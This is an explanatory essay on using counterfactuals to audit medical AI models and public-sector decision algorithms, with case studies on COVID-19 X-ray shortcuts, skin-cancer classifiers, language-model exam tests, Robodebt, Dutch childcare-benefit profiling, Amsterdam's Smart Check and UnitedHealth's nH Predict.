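
A doctor can use a counterfactual to check a model's diagnosis of one patient, and auditors can use thousands of them to check the model itself. The evidence for the second use is much stronger. Audits have found specific faults in models that read X-rays and photographs of skin, and auditors can confirm a suspected fault by altering an image themselves and running the model again. Audits can't establish whether counterfactuals help doctors catch wrong diagnoses, because that requires experiments with doctors.

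A single counterfactual also cannot reveal a pattern. Suppose a skin cancer classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) labelled a mole malignant but would have labelled it benign if the photograph had been slightly less yellow. The doctor has some reason to doubt the output, but cannot tell whether the model often depends on colour balance or this mole was close to the threshold. An auditor who finds that the same change would alter the output for hundreds of photographs has found a fault in the model. DeGrave (2024) notes in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that groups who developed COVID-19 detectors included only one to three heat maps in their evaluations.

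### How a generator alters an image

Because changes found by adjusting single pixels are often too faint to see, auditors use a generator, a neural network that learns to produce realistic images. One method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, trains a generator for a particular classifier, roughly as follows:

1. The auditors keep the classifier fixed and collect many images of the kind it reads.
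2. The generator receives an image and a target, such as "benign", and produces an altered image.
3. The classifier scores the altered image, and the generator incurs a penalty if the score misses the target.
4. The generator incurs further penalties if the image looks artificial or differs too much from the original. A second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones, judges whether it looks artificial.
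5. The training program adjusts the generator's weights to reduce these penalties and repeats the process over the whole collection.

The trained generator can then produce a benign and a malignant version of any similar image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues describe a benign version of a skin lesion with lighter, more even pigmentation and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. If each of those differences pushes the score towards "benign", the comparison shows that the classifier uses both the pigmentation and the spots, whereas a heat map would only have highlighted the lesion. A dermatologist has to name the differences and judge whether they are relevant to the diagnosis.

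### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that such models relied on shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. The groups had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering style on the images, would then predict the disease perfectly.

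DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks in the same way. They took the positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the negative ones from more than 112,000 X-rays at a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on new images from the same source and poorly on images from other sources, even though the infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish images came from the same region.

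The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the new images. Because an infected patient can have normal-looking lungs, the researchers also tried counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, but this did not help either.

To see what the diagnostic networks could be using, the researchers trained a generator called a CycleGAN to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive, and the reverse. One network converts an image and another converts it back. Training penalises any failure to recover the original, so the converted image has to stay similar to it. When the generator added COVID-19, it made the lungs cloudier, which matches what radiologists look for. But it also frequently added or removed the markers that label the left and right sides of the body, and changed the brightness at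 the edges of the image, probably because the two sources of X-rays positioned patients differently.

A CycleGAN learns the differences between two sets of images without using the classifier, so it could not show whether the classifier relied on the markers. To test this, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran the classifier again. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds as much in the positive image, and only four raised them as much in the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

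The swap is the most convincing part of the study because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. They had already learned from testing on images from Spain that something was wrong, and had used the heat maps and the generator to work out where to look. The networks were replicas, so the study does not prove that each published model had the same fault, though those models learned from data with the same flaw.

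Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from the other dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that partly detected sex would look accurate at both. The researchers concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results support requiring it for audits before deployment, but the team did not test whether a radiologist would benefit from an explanation with every X-ray.

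### Five skin cancer classifiers

The 2023 dermatology audit examined five classifiers, using existing ones instead of replicas wherever possible. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were ModelDerm, an academic classifier; a reproduction of DeepDerm, a well-known academic model; and a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition. The audit could not include models from other developers, who declined to share them in full.

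DeGrave and colleagues first tested how well the classifiers distinguished melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. None performed satisfactorily on the one test set that certainly did not overlap with any classifier's training data. That set included diverse skin tones and rare diseases. A hospital could reasonably have rejected the classifiers on this result alone, but it would not have known what they were getting wrong.

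The researchers then trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type. The images were either ordinary photographs or close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of skin. The researchers discarded counterfactuals that did not cross the classifier's threshold or had visible defects. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had classified as malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences.

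The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which appeared in most pairs. The classifiers generally treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. DeepDerm and the two apps also used irregular pigment networks, another sign that dermatologists look for.

But the classifiers also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image. Relying on colour balance is the clearer fault, because the balance depends on the camera and lighting. The texture of the surrounding skin is harder to judge, because it can show sun damage, which raises the risk of skin cancer. The audit can show that a classifier uses a feature, but dermatologists have to decide whether it should.

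The counts also don't measure how strongly a feature affects the score. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a feature may appear often because it is common in the images, because the generator tends to alter it, or because dermatologists notice it easily. A faint change might affect the score greatly and still be missing from the dermatologists' lists. This is plausible because classifiers can predict a patient's race from X-rays and sex from photographs of the retina, and doctors do not know how. Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) studied how classifiers make such predictions in *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*.

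Later researchers have also used counterfactual images to locate disease. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, describes COIN, a method for scans of kidney tumours. A generator alters an abnormal scan until the classifier calls it normal, and a program subtracts the new scan from the old one. The difference gives a rough outline of the tumour, so radiologists have fewer outlines to draw by hand. In tests with scans from Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, COIN outlined tumours better than attribution methods.

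This works only if the classifier recognises the tumour itself. If it relied on a marker at the edge of the scan, the subtraction would outline the marker. Comparing the subtraction with an outline of the tumour that somebody has already drawn therefore also tests the classifier, because a mismatch in location suggests a shortcut.

### Changes the classifier never used

A generator can make changes that don't affect the classifier's answer. Suppose most melanoma photographs in a collection include a ruler and most photographs of harmless moles do not. A generator that makes a mole look malignant may darken it and add a ruler, because that is what realistic melanoma photographs look like. If the classifier responded only to the darkening, a dermatologist who sees both changes could wrongly report that it relies on rulers.

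The risk is greatest with a CycleGAN, which is trained without the classifier, but training a generator with the classifier does not eliminate it. DeGrave and colleagues found that the published version of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration could alter features irrelevant to the classifier's output, and changed the training to discourage this. They also compared a benign and a malignant version of each image, rather than the original and one altered version. If the generator slightly blurs its images, the blur appears in both versions, so viewers do not mistake it for a reason behind the classifier's output.

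The surest check is to make one change at a time and run the classifier again, as with the X-ray markers. DeGrave mentions a more direct example, in which investigators suspected that a skin cancer detector approved for sale in Europe responded to the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. They drew on patients' skin with the ink and compared the detector's outputs before and after. Because they didn't use a generator to alter the images, nothing else in them had to change.

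A doctor with one counterfactual image may notice that the background has changed along with the lesion, but usually can't restore the background and get a new score. A tool that let doctors undo each change separately would make single images more useful for scrutiny.

### Altering a case for a language model

With a language model, which reads and writes text, anyone who can type can change one fact in a case and run it again. One exam question concerns a man who weighs 50 kg and needs heparin, a drug against blood clots, after a ten-hour flight. The question supplies the other numbers, and the right first dose is

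60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units.

If a tester changes only the weight to 100 kg, the right dose doubles to 3,000 units. A model that still answers 1,500 has not accounted for the weight. If the tester changes only the length of the flight, the dose should stay the same. A good test includes both kinds of change, because a model that never changes its answer would pass the flight-length test, and a model that answers at random would often appear to pass the weight test.

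In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In one test, they kept the clinical facts and added a sentence that described the patient as a white, black or Hispanic man or woman. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the original question, which gave 5,400 comparisons.

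The paper reports that 1,097 answers changed, or 20.3 per cent. But its rates for the individual models range from 16.0 to 59.3 per cent and average 36 per cent. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate should equal that average, which would mean 1,944 changed answers. The overall rate is therefore uncertain.

It is also unclear how many of the changes in the model's answers had anything to do with race or sex. The added sentence gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the program did not recognise an age at the start of the question. One altered case introduced a 45-year-old white man and then, in the same sentence, the 25-year-old woman the question was about. The model changed its answer for four of the six descriptions of this patient, but this may have been because the case no longer made sense. Another question was about the statistics of a study and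 had no patient to describe.

The researchers also ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary and compared each altered case with a single baseline answer, so some answers would have changed even if the question had stayed the same. Some changes may also be medically correct, since certain diseases are more common in one sex or in some populations. A better test would replace the description already in the case, run the unaltered case many times to measure the random variation, and have doctors decide where the description should matter.

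### Asking the model what would change its answer

A doctor might instead ask the language model what would have changed its diagnosis. This is quicker than altering the case, but the reply is also generated text and may not match how the model behaves. For example, it may include a fact that sounds medically important, even though changing that fact in the case would not change the diagnosis.

Purkayastha and colleagues tested replies of this sort. They picked one of the other answer options and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make it correct. The model then rewrote the case and answered it again. A counterfactual counted as valid if the model chose the intended option and the change was plausible and small. They asked for a change that would make another answer correct, which isn't quite the same as one that would change the model's answer, but in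 a reliable model the two should usually coincide.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25.3 per cent, were valid. In 385 attempts, or 43 per cent, the model's answer did not change as proposed. In another 175, the model changed too much of the case, and in 104 it restated the intended answer instead of changing a clinical fact. The other eight were unreadable.

| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals | Answers changed by a demographic description |
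|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

DeepSeek's model answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4o mini but produced fewer than half as many valid counterfactuals. Evidently, a model can be better at answering questions but worse at identifying what would change the answers. In one case, GPT-4o mini correctly chose the finding most specific to a young man's bowel disease. When asked for a change that would make another finding correct, it proposed making the patient a woman, but it gave the same answer for the altered case. That answer was still right, but a doctor who had asked only for the counterfactual would have believed that the answer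 depended on the patient's sex.

The success rate is low partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers took the first option that differed from the model's answer, however far-fetched it was for that patient. Some options would be correct only if the patient had a different disease, and a single small change can hardly make that true. GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, also judged the plausibility of most of the changes, and no doctor checked its judgements. None of the six models was among the most capable available in September 2026, so newer ones may do better.

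These weaknesses cast more doubt on the percentages than on the practical lesson. A doctor who wants to know whether a fact affects a language model's diagnosis should change the fact and run the case several times in new conversations. The model's own suggestion can be a useful starting point if the doctor then tests it.

### Diagnosis by imagined cure

Counterfactuals can also be used to diagnose patients, without explaining a model. Jonathan Richens, Ciarán Lee and Saurabh Johri proposed a way to do this in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020). Diagnostic programs commonly rank diseases by their probability given the symptoms. Richens and colleagues instead ask which symptoms would disappear if a doctor could cure a given disease.

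Suppose a patient with a fever and a cough has a 95 per cent chance of having mild asthma, mostly because of her medical history, and a 70 per cent chance of having pneumonia. Asthma ranks first by probability, but curing it would leave the fever and probably the cough, so on average perhaps 0.1 of her two symptoms would disappear. Curing pneumonia might remove 1.3 on average, even allowing for the chance that she does not have it. A doctor looking for the cause of her symptoms therefore needs the counterfactual ranking, which puts pneumonia first.

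The calculation follows Pearl's three steps, and the hypothetical change is curing one disease. It needs a causal model of how diseases produce symptoms, and its answers are only as good as that model.

Richens and colleagues compared the method with 44 doctors on written cases. A program that ranked diseases by probability was about as accurate as the average doctor, placing in the top 48 per cent of doctors. The counterfactual version placed in the top 25 per cent. This is good evidence that asking the causal question improves a ranking of diseases, though written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient and noticing what the patient has not mentioned.

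The "what if" here is about the patient's body, whereas a counterfactual explanation is about a program's input. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" at the top of the list still does not know why the program ranked it first. An explanation would be something like "asthma would have ranked first if the input had not included a fever", and someone would have to compute it separately.

### Prevention advice for type 2 diabetes

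Advice on preventing a disease also depends on causes in the body, but researchers have tried to derive it from counterfactual explanations. In *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022) used Canadian medical records to suggest how people could lower their risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. They used data on 2,791 patients who later developed the disease and 2,791 who did not, with ten inputs for each patient, including age, blood sugar, blood pressure, body mass index and several blood fats.

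Their model draws one region around the records of high-risk patients and another around those of low-risk patients. To advise a high-risk patient, a program generates 10,000 points in the low-risk region and picks the one closest to the patient's record, keeping age and sex fixed. The closest point tends to lie at the region's edge, where a small relapse would put the patient back at high risk, so the researchers also made a smaller low-risk region that takes larger improvements to reach.

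All the counterfactuals were valid, in that they fell in the low-risk region, but this shows only that the search worked. The model with the original regions classified 59 per cent of new patients correctly, and guessing would have been right about half the time because the two groups were the same size. A move from one region to the other is therefore weak evidence about anyone's real risk.

Seven clinicians assessed some of the advice. For a 63-year-old woman, the targets included lower blood sugar, lower blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 instead of 28.7. All seven agreed the targets were reasonable. But the targets also included lowering her HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8, although the study gives the optimal level for women as above 1.3. For a severely obese man, the program suggested reducing his body mass index from 44.1 to 40. Three of the seven disagreed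 with his targets, and the main criticism was that this reduction was too small to help.

Among the study's women without high blood pressure, the median suggested change in body mass index was slightly above zero, so about half of their targets included an increase. For a quarter of these women, the increase was more than 3 units. No doctor would recommend this to prevent diabetes. The program can suggest it because it picks the closest point in the low-risk region, and that point may combine a higher body mass index with better values for other measurements. Chou and colleagues' objection about spurious correlations is decisive here because the targets are meant to tell patients what to change.

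The data could not have revealed the effects of a change. The researchers averaged each patient's measurements over as much as five years, so the model compared different people and never saw what happened when one person's values improved. For blood pressure, for example, it learned something about

P(diabetes | blood pressure is 114),

while the patient needs to know

P(diabetes | treatment lowers blood pressure to 114).

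People whose blood pressure is naturally 114 may also exercise more or have healthier parents, and a pill would give the patient neither advantage.

Anyone who gives such advice would need evidence that changing each measurement lowers the risk of diabetes, and by how much. They would also need evidence about each treatment used to change it. The surveyed clinicians mentioned exercise, diet and the drug metformin as ways to lower blood sugar, but these affect the body differently, and some patients cannot exercise or take metformin. The evidence would also have to cover changing several measurements together, since a change that improves one can worsen another.

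Lenatti and colleagues call for research into the causal relationships. A randomised trial would provide the strongest evidence. Researchers could give some high-risk patients the personalised targets and others the usual advice about diet, exercise and weight, then count how many in each group developed diabetes over several years. This comparison matters because the targets are only worth computing if they prevent more diabetes than the usual advice does.

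## Public decisions about individual people

A doctor who doubts an alert can examine the patient, but an official who decides about a benefit usually has only a file. The claimant often has a document that would correct the file, such as a payslip or a nursery's attendance record, but can't know which one to send unless the authority explains what it concluded and from which facts.

How much an authority should explain depends on what it is doing. Someone whose claim it refuses needs to know which condition they failed and on what evidence. Someone it demands money from also needs to see the calculation, because the authority is claiming that a debt exists. Investigations are harder because officials have not decided anything yet and fraudsters might exploit an explanation. That risk is a fair reason to withhold some details from the person under investigation, at least for a while, but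 not from the official who reviews the case. It is a weaker reason if the authority stops the person's payments before it has found anything wrong.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the department worked from tax records of income for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the procedure:

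1. Take the person's annual employment income from the tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment.

Take a woman who earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or $2,000 in each. In the other 13 she earned nothing, claimed a benefit and correctly reported no income. Averaging assigns her 26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 for every fortnight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. The program then calculates that in each fortnight without work she was entitled to only

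600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200.

She received $600, so the program finds an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 over the 13 fortnights. In fact she owes nothing.

A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed the benefit in 13 fortnights and falsely reported no income would get the same demand, but he would owe the money. His annual income and his reports to the department are identical to hers, so no calculation from those two inputs could distinguish their cases, and the department would need other evidence, such as a payslip.

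The Robodebt scheme was based on the false premise that people on benefits earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme, found that hardly any recipients who worked had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In Austaxpolicy, he gives the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. A student who graduates and starts a full-time job halfway through the tax year would appear to have been earning wages while still studying.

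A search for counterfactual explanations would have produced statements that were true but of little use to the woman in the example. She would have had no debt if she had earned at most $5,200 that year, because her average would then have been $200. She would also have had no debt if she had reported $1,000 for each fortnight without work. But that report would have been false and would have cost her $5,200 in benefits she was entitled to.

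A tester could expose the flaw only by changing something that ought to matter and noticing that the result stays the same. If the woman had earned the $26,000 in a single fortnight, or over 20 fortnights, the average would still be $1,000. Counterfactual methods would miss this flaw because they search for changes that alter the output.

Robodebt is a poor example of an opaque model, because its formula is a division by 26 and hardly anyone needed a test to understand it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, the Royal Commission found that the process was flawed from the outset, did not calculate income by the method the law required, and frequently produced inaccurate results.

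The department also made people disprove their debts. An average above the reported income was a good reason to ask the recipient about it, but Robodebt raised a debt if the recipient didn't answer. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes this as shifting the onus of proof from the agency to the recipients. The scheme went back to the tax year 2010–11, so somebody contacted in 2016 might have needed payslips from more than five years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to obtain the payslips itself. A clear explanation of the averaging would have helped people who still had their payslips much more than those who had thrown them away.

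The people meant to scrutinise the scheme also lacked an explanation. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet in 2015 did not disclose the averaging or the legal obstacles to it, which government lawyers had raised. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had intentionally misled others, one by misleading another department while the Cabinet submission was being prepared and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people referred to it of corrupt conduct. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and referred no one for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

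Some recipients contested their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia mentions numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued for years. Each ruling settled one person's debt but left the formula in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions. Without such arrangements, an agency can lose many cases on the same grounds without having to change the rule.

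The government abandoned the method after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful. It cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected on them. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports a further settlement of A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

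The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear path to review, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. That pause might have helped the woman with the false debt more than any explanation of the formula.

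### Nationality as an input in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. Its system included a model that selected applications for checking. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked.

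The tax authority began using the model in 2013 and trained it on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen inputs, such as the distance between the home and the nursery, and returned a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications to check by hand. The authority usually asked for supporting documents, and the check could delay a parent's payment. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the consequence as suspended benefits and an investigation.

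The official who checked an application could not see which inputs had raised its score. Not knowing the model's reasons can help an official look at the file with an open mind, but it also prevents the official from dismissing a suspicion that rests on a bad reason, and one of the model's reasons in this case was that the parent was not Dutch.

The simplest test for direct use of nationality is to change only that input in an application and run the model again. If the score changes, the model uses nationality. The test would have worked here, because a scorecard from May 2018 assigns 8 points to one value of the nationality field and −1 to the other, a difference of 9 points between otherwise identical applications. The scorecard gives the values as codes, so readers cannot tell from it which parents received the 8 points. Running one application as Dutch and then as non-Dutch would have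 shown this. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk.

A tester should look at the score as well as the selection. Suppose, with invented totals, that staff check every application with at least 100 points, and that being non-Dutch adds nine points. A non-Dutch parent with 104 points would have had 95 as a Dutch citizen and escaped the check. Another with 130 points would have had 121, and staff would still have checked the application. A counterfactual explanation of the second parent's selection need not mention nationality, although the model added the same nine points for both parents.

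The director also said that nationality alone was never enough for a high score, but the same is true of most inputs in a model with dozens of them, and it does not help the parent with 104 points. A better defence is that nationality was somewhat relevant to entitlement, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. However, the model had no input for lawful residence itself. The regulator concluded that using nationality was discriminatory, and that it was unnecessary because a less intrusive alternative existed.

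In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks, and the director did not correct this until April 2019. An auditor with access to the model would not have had to rely on either statement.

### Inputs that stand in for nationality

The office removed the nationality input in October 2018 because training had shown that it no longer improved the predictions. After that, changing an applicant's nationality would not have changed their score, but this does not prove that the model treated Dutch and foreign parents alike. An input can stop adding predictive value because the groups no longer differ in how often they make mistakes, or because other inputs already carry the same information. The tax authority said that public information and a better application form had reduced errors. That may be right, but it does not rule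 out that other inputs carried the same information as nationality.

The tax authority's secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters may have been such a stand-in. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, being on the list raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit, and an audit found that the authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". People could not find out why they were on the list. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that the regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for the blacklist, after an earlier fine of €2.75 million over the childcare benefit scandal.

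Suppose a model ignores nationality but adds nine points to the score of anyone on such a list. Suppose also that the list includes 30 per cent of non-Dutch parents and 5 per cent of Dutch parents, because officials had investigated foreigners more often. The list then adds 2.7 points to the average non-Dutch score and 0.45 to the average Dutch score. A tester who changes only a parent's nationality will find no effect on any score, because the change doesn't affect whether the parent is on the list.

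To detect the difference, an auditor can compare how often the model selects Dutch and non-Dutch parents whose applications were correct. Officials must check a random sample for this, because if they check only suspicious applications, they don't learn how many of the others were correct. An auditor could also ask a causal question: would this parent be on the list if she had always been Dutch? The answer depends on how officials compiled the list, so the auditor can't find it by rerunning the model.

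In November 2024 the same regulator also found that the algorithm the Dutch student finance agency used to look for grant abuse was discriminatory. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that one of its inputs was type of education. If students from migrant families are more common in some types of education than in others, this seemingly harmless input can act as a proxy for migrant background.

Tests of a model also cannot reveal what staff do without it. Associated Press (2020) reported that the Dutch tax office had targeted people because they held two nationalities. The regulator found that the model did not use second nationalities and counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. But even a perfectly fair model would not have protected parents from the separate searches by nationality that officials ran when looking for organised fraud. In two investigations, officials requested a list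 of all applicants of a particular nationality.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, the same readable sum of curves that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

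The city compared outcomes for different groups, since nationality was not an input to the model and a test that changed only nationality would have been pointless. The city found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers then gave the training cases different weights, which reduced the gap in their tests.

The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch citizens and women wrongly flagged more often. The model also selected more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed it. The city ended the project.

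The city's scrutiny is encouraging because it set out to measure wrong suspicions and stopped when it found them. The case is less encouraging about explanation. Anyone could read the model's curves, and a counterfactual could have told an applicant that fewer earlier claims would have kept her off the list, but neither would have revealed that the model treated women worse. That emerged only from counting the errors in each group. The first correction's success in tests also did not reliably predict its results with new applicants. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

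### nH Predict and the length of care

The parties to an American dispute disagree about whether a model made the decisions. Many older Americans get their public Medicare benefits through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. One of these insurers, UnitedHealth, owns naviHealth, which uses a program called nH Predict for patients recovering in skilled nursing facilities after a hospital stay.

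*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of a program that predicts how many days of care a patient should need. The program compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families allege that the company used the program in place of doctors' judgement.

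The company denies this. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that its staff use the tool to suggest care and help patients and families plan the next step.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that federal law pre-empted most of the plaintiffs' claims, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. Both claims are based on the insurer's documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly defers the question of whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

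The same order requires the company to hand over documents about how the program works, whether its developers designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluates the staff who recommend care. The company may withhold the program's data, rules and source code, which the court did not consider relevant to the contract claims. That makes sense legally, because the contract covers who decides, not how well the program predicts. But without the program, the plaintiffs cannot test how changing a patient's record would change the predicted number of days.

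In August 2026 the parties were still arguing about whether the company could add a new defence. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that it is too late to do so, and that customers overpaid for a review by professionals that they did not get. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected customers. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

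The most widely quoted number in the dispute, an alleged error rate of 90 per cent, comes from the complaint, which states that about 90 per cent of denials were reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share could be far below 90 per cent. It could also be high, since many patients may have been too ill to appeal. The court order cites a better-documented figure from a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase is consistent with the allegations, but the insurer may have changed other practices at the same time.

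A counterfactual explanation could help a family in Lokken's position if the record was wrong. Suppose the program would have predicted 35 days instead of 19 if the patient had needed help to stand up. A daughter who watches two nurses lift her father out of bed every morning would know what to object to. If the record is right, she learns little from the counterfactual about whether 19 days are enough. Even a perfect prediction of how long similar patients stayed would not prove that this patient can go home. Some of those patients may also have left because an insurer stopped paying, and the program would then have been trained to count past refusals as recoveries. The pneumonia models had a similar flaw, since they treated the results of intensive care as evidence of low risk.

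It would also not show the role of the human reviewer. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that the target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it could be disciplined. For a prediction of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the company applied the target to individual patients, a reviewer had practically no room to disagree with the prediction. A target for the average across many patients would leave more room, because a longer stay for one could balance a shorter stay for another.

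In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) asks whether people in such arrangements interpret outputs or merely ratify them. To answer that for nH Predict, an investigator would need a counterfactual about the reviewer, namely whether the same doctor would have approved more days if the screen had shown 35. The investigator could compare decisions about similar patients who had different predictions, or give reviewers the same file with different predictions.

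### Recourse and contesting

Telling a claimant what to change assumes that the decision was right. The woman with the false Robodebt could have avoided it by earning less, and a Dutch parent might have lowered her risk score by choosing a nursery closer to home. Even if accurate, these explanations would insult people who had done nothing wrong.

Whether people contest a decision or change their circumstances and reapply also affects how much money they get. Suppose an agency refuses a claimant a benefit of $600 a month in January because its records show savings of $9,000 and the limit is $6,000. It tells her that she would qualify with savings of $6,000 or less. If the record is correct, this is useful advice, and she can apply again once her savings have fallen. But suppose $4,000 of the money belongs to her mother, whose bills she pays from the same account, and the rules count only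 the claimant's own money. Then she had $5,000 and already qualified in January. If she moves her mother's money, applies again and receives the benefit from June, she loses five months of payments, or $3,000. If she contests the refusal and wins, the agency should pay her from January.

The same counterfactual can support either response, depending on what else the letter says. A letter that gives only the $6,000 target points her towards recourse, but she can see the mistake if it also gives the recorded $9,000, the account it came from and the rule about whose money counts. The letter should explain how to object before it suggests what to change, because someone who has already started following the advice may not think of appealing until the deadline has passed.

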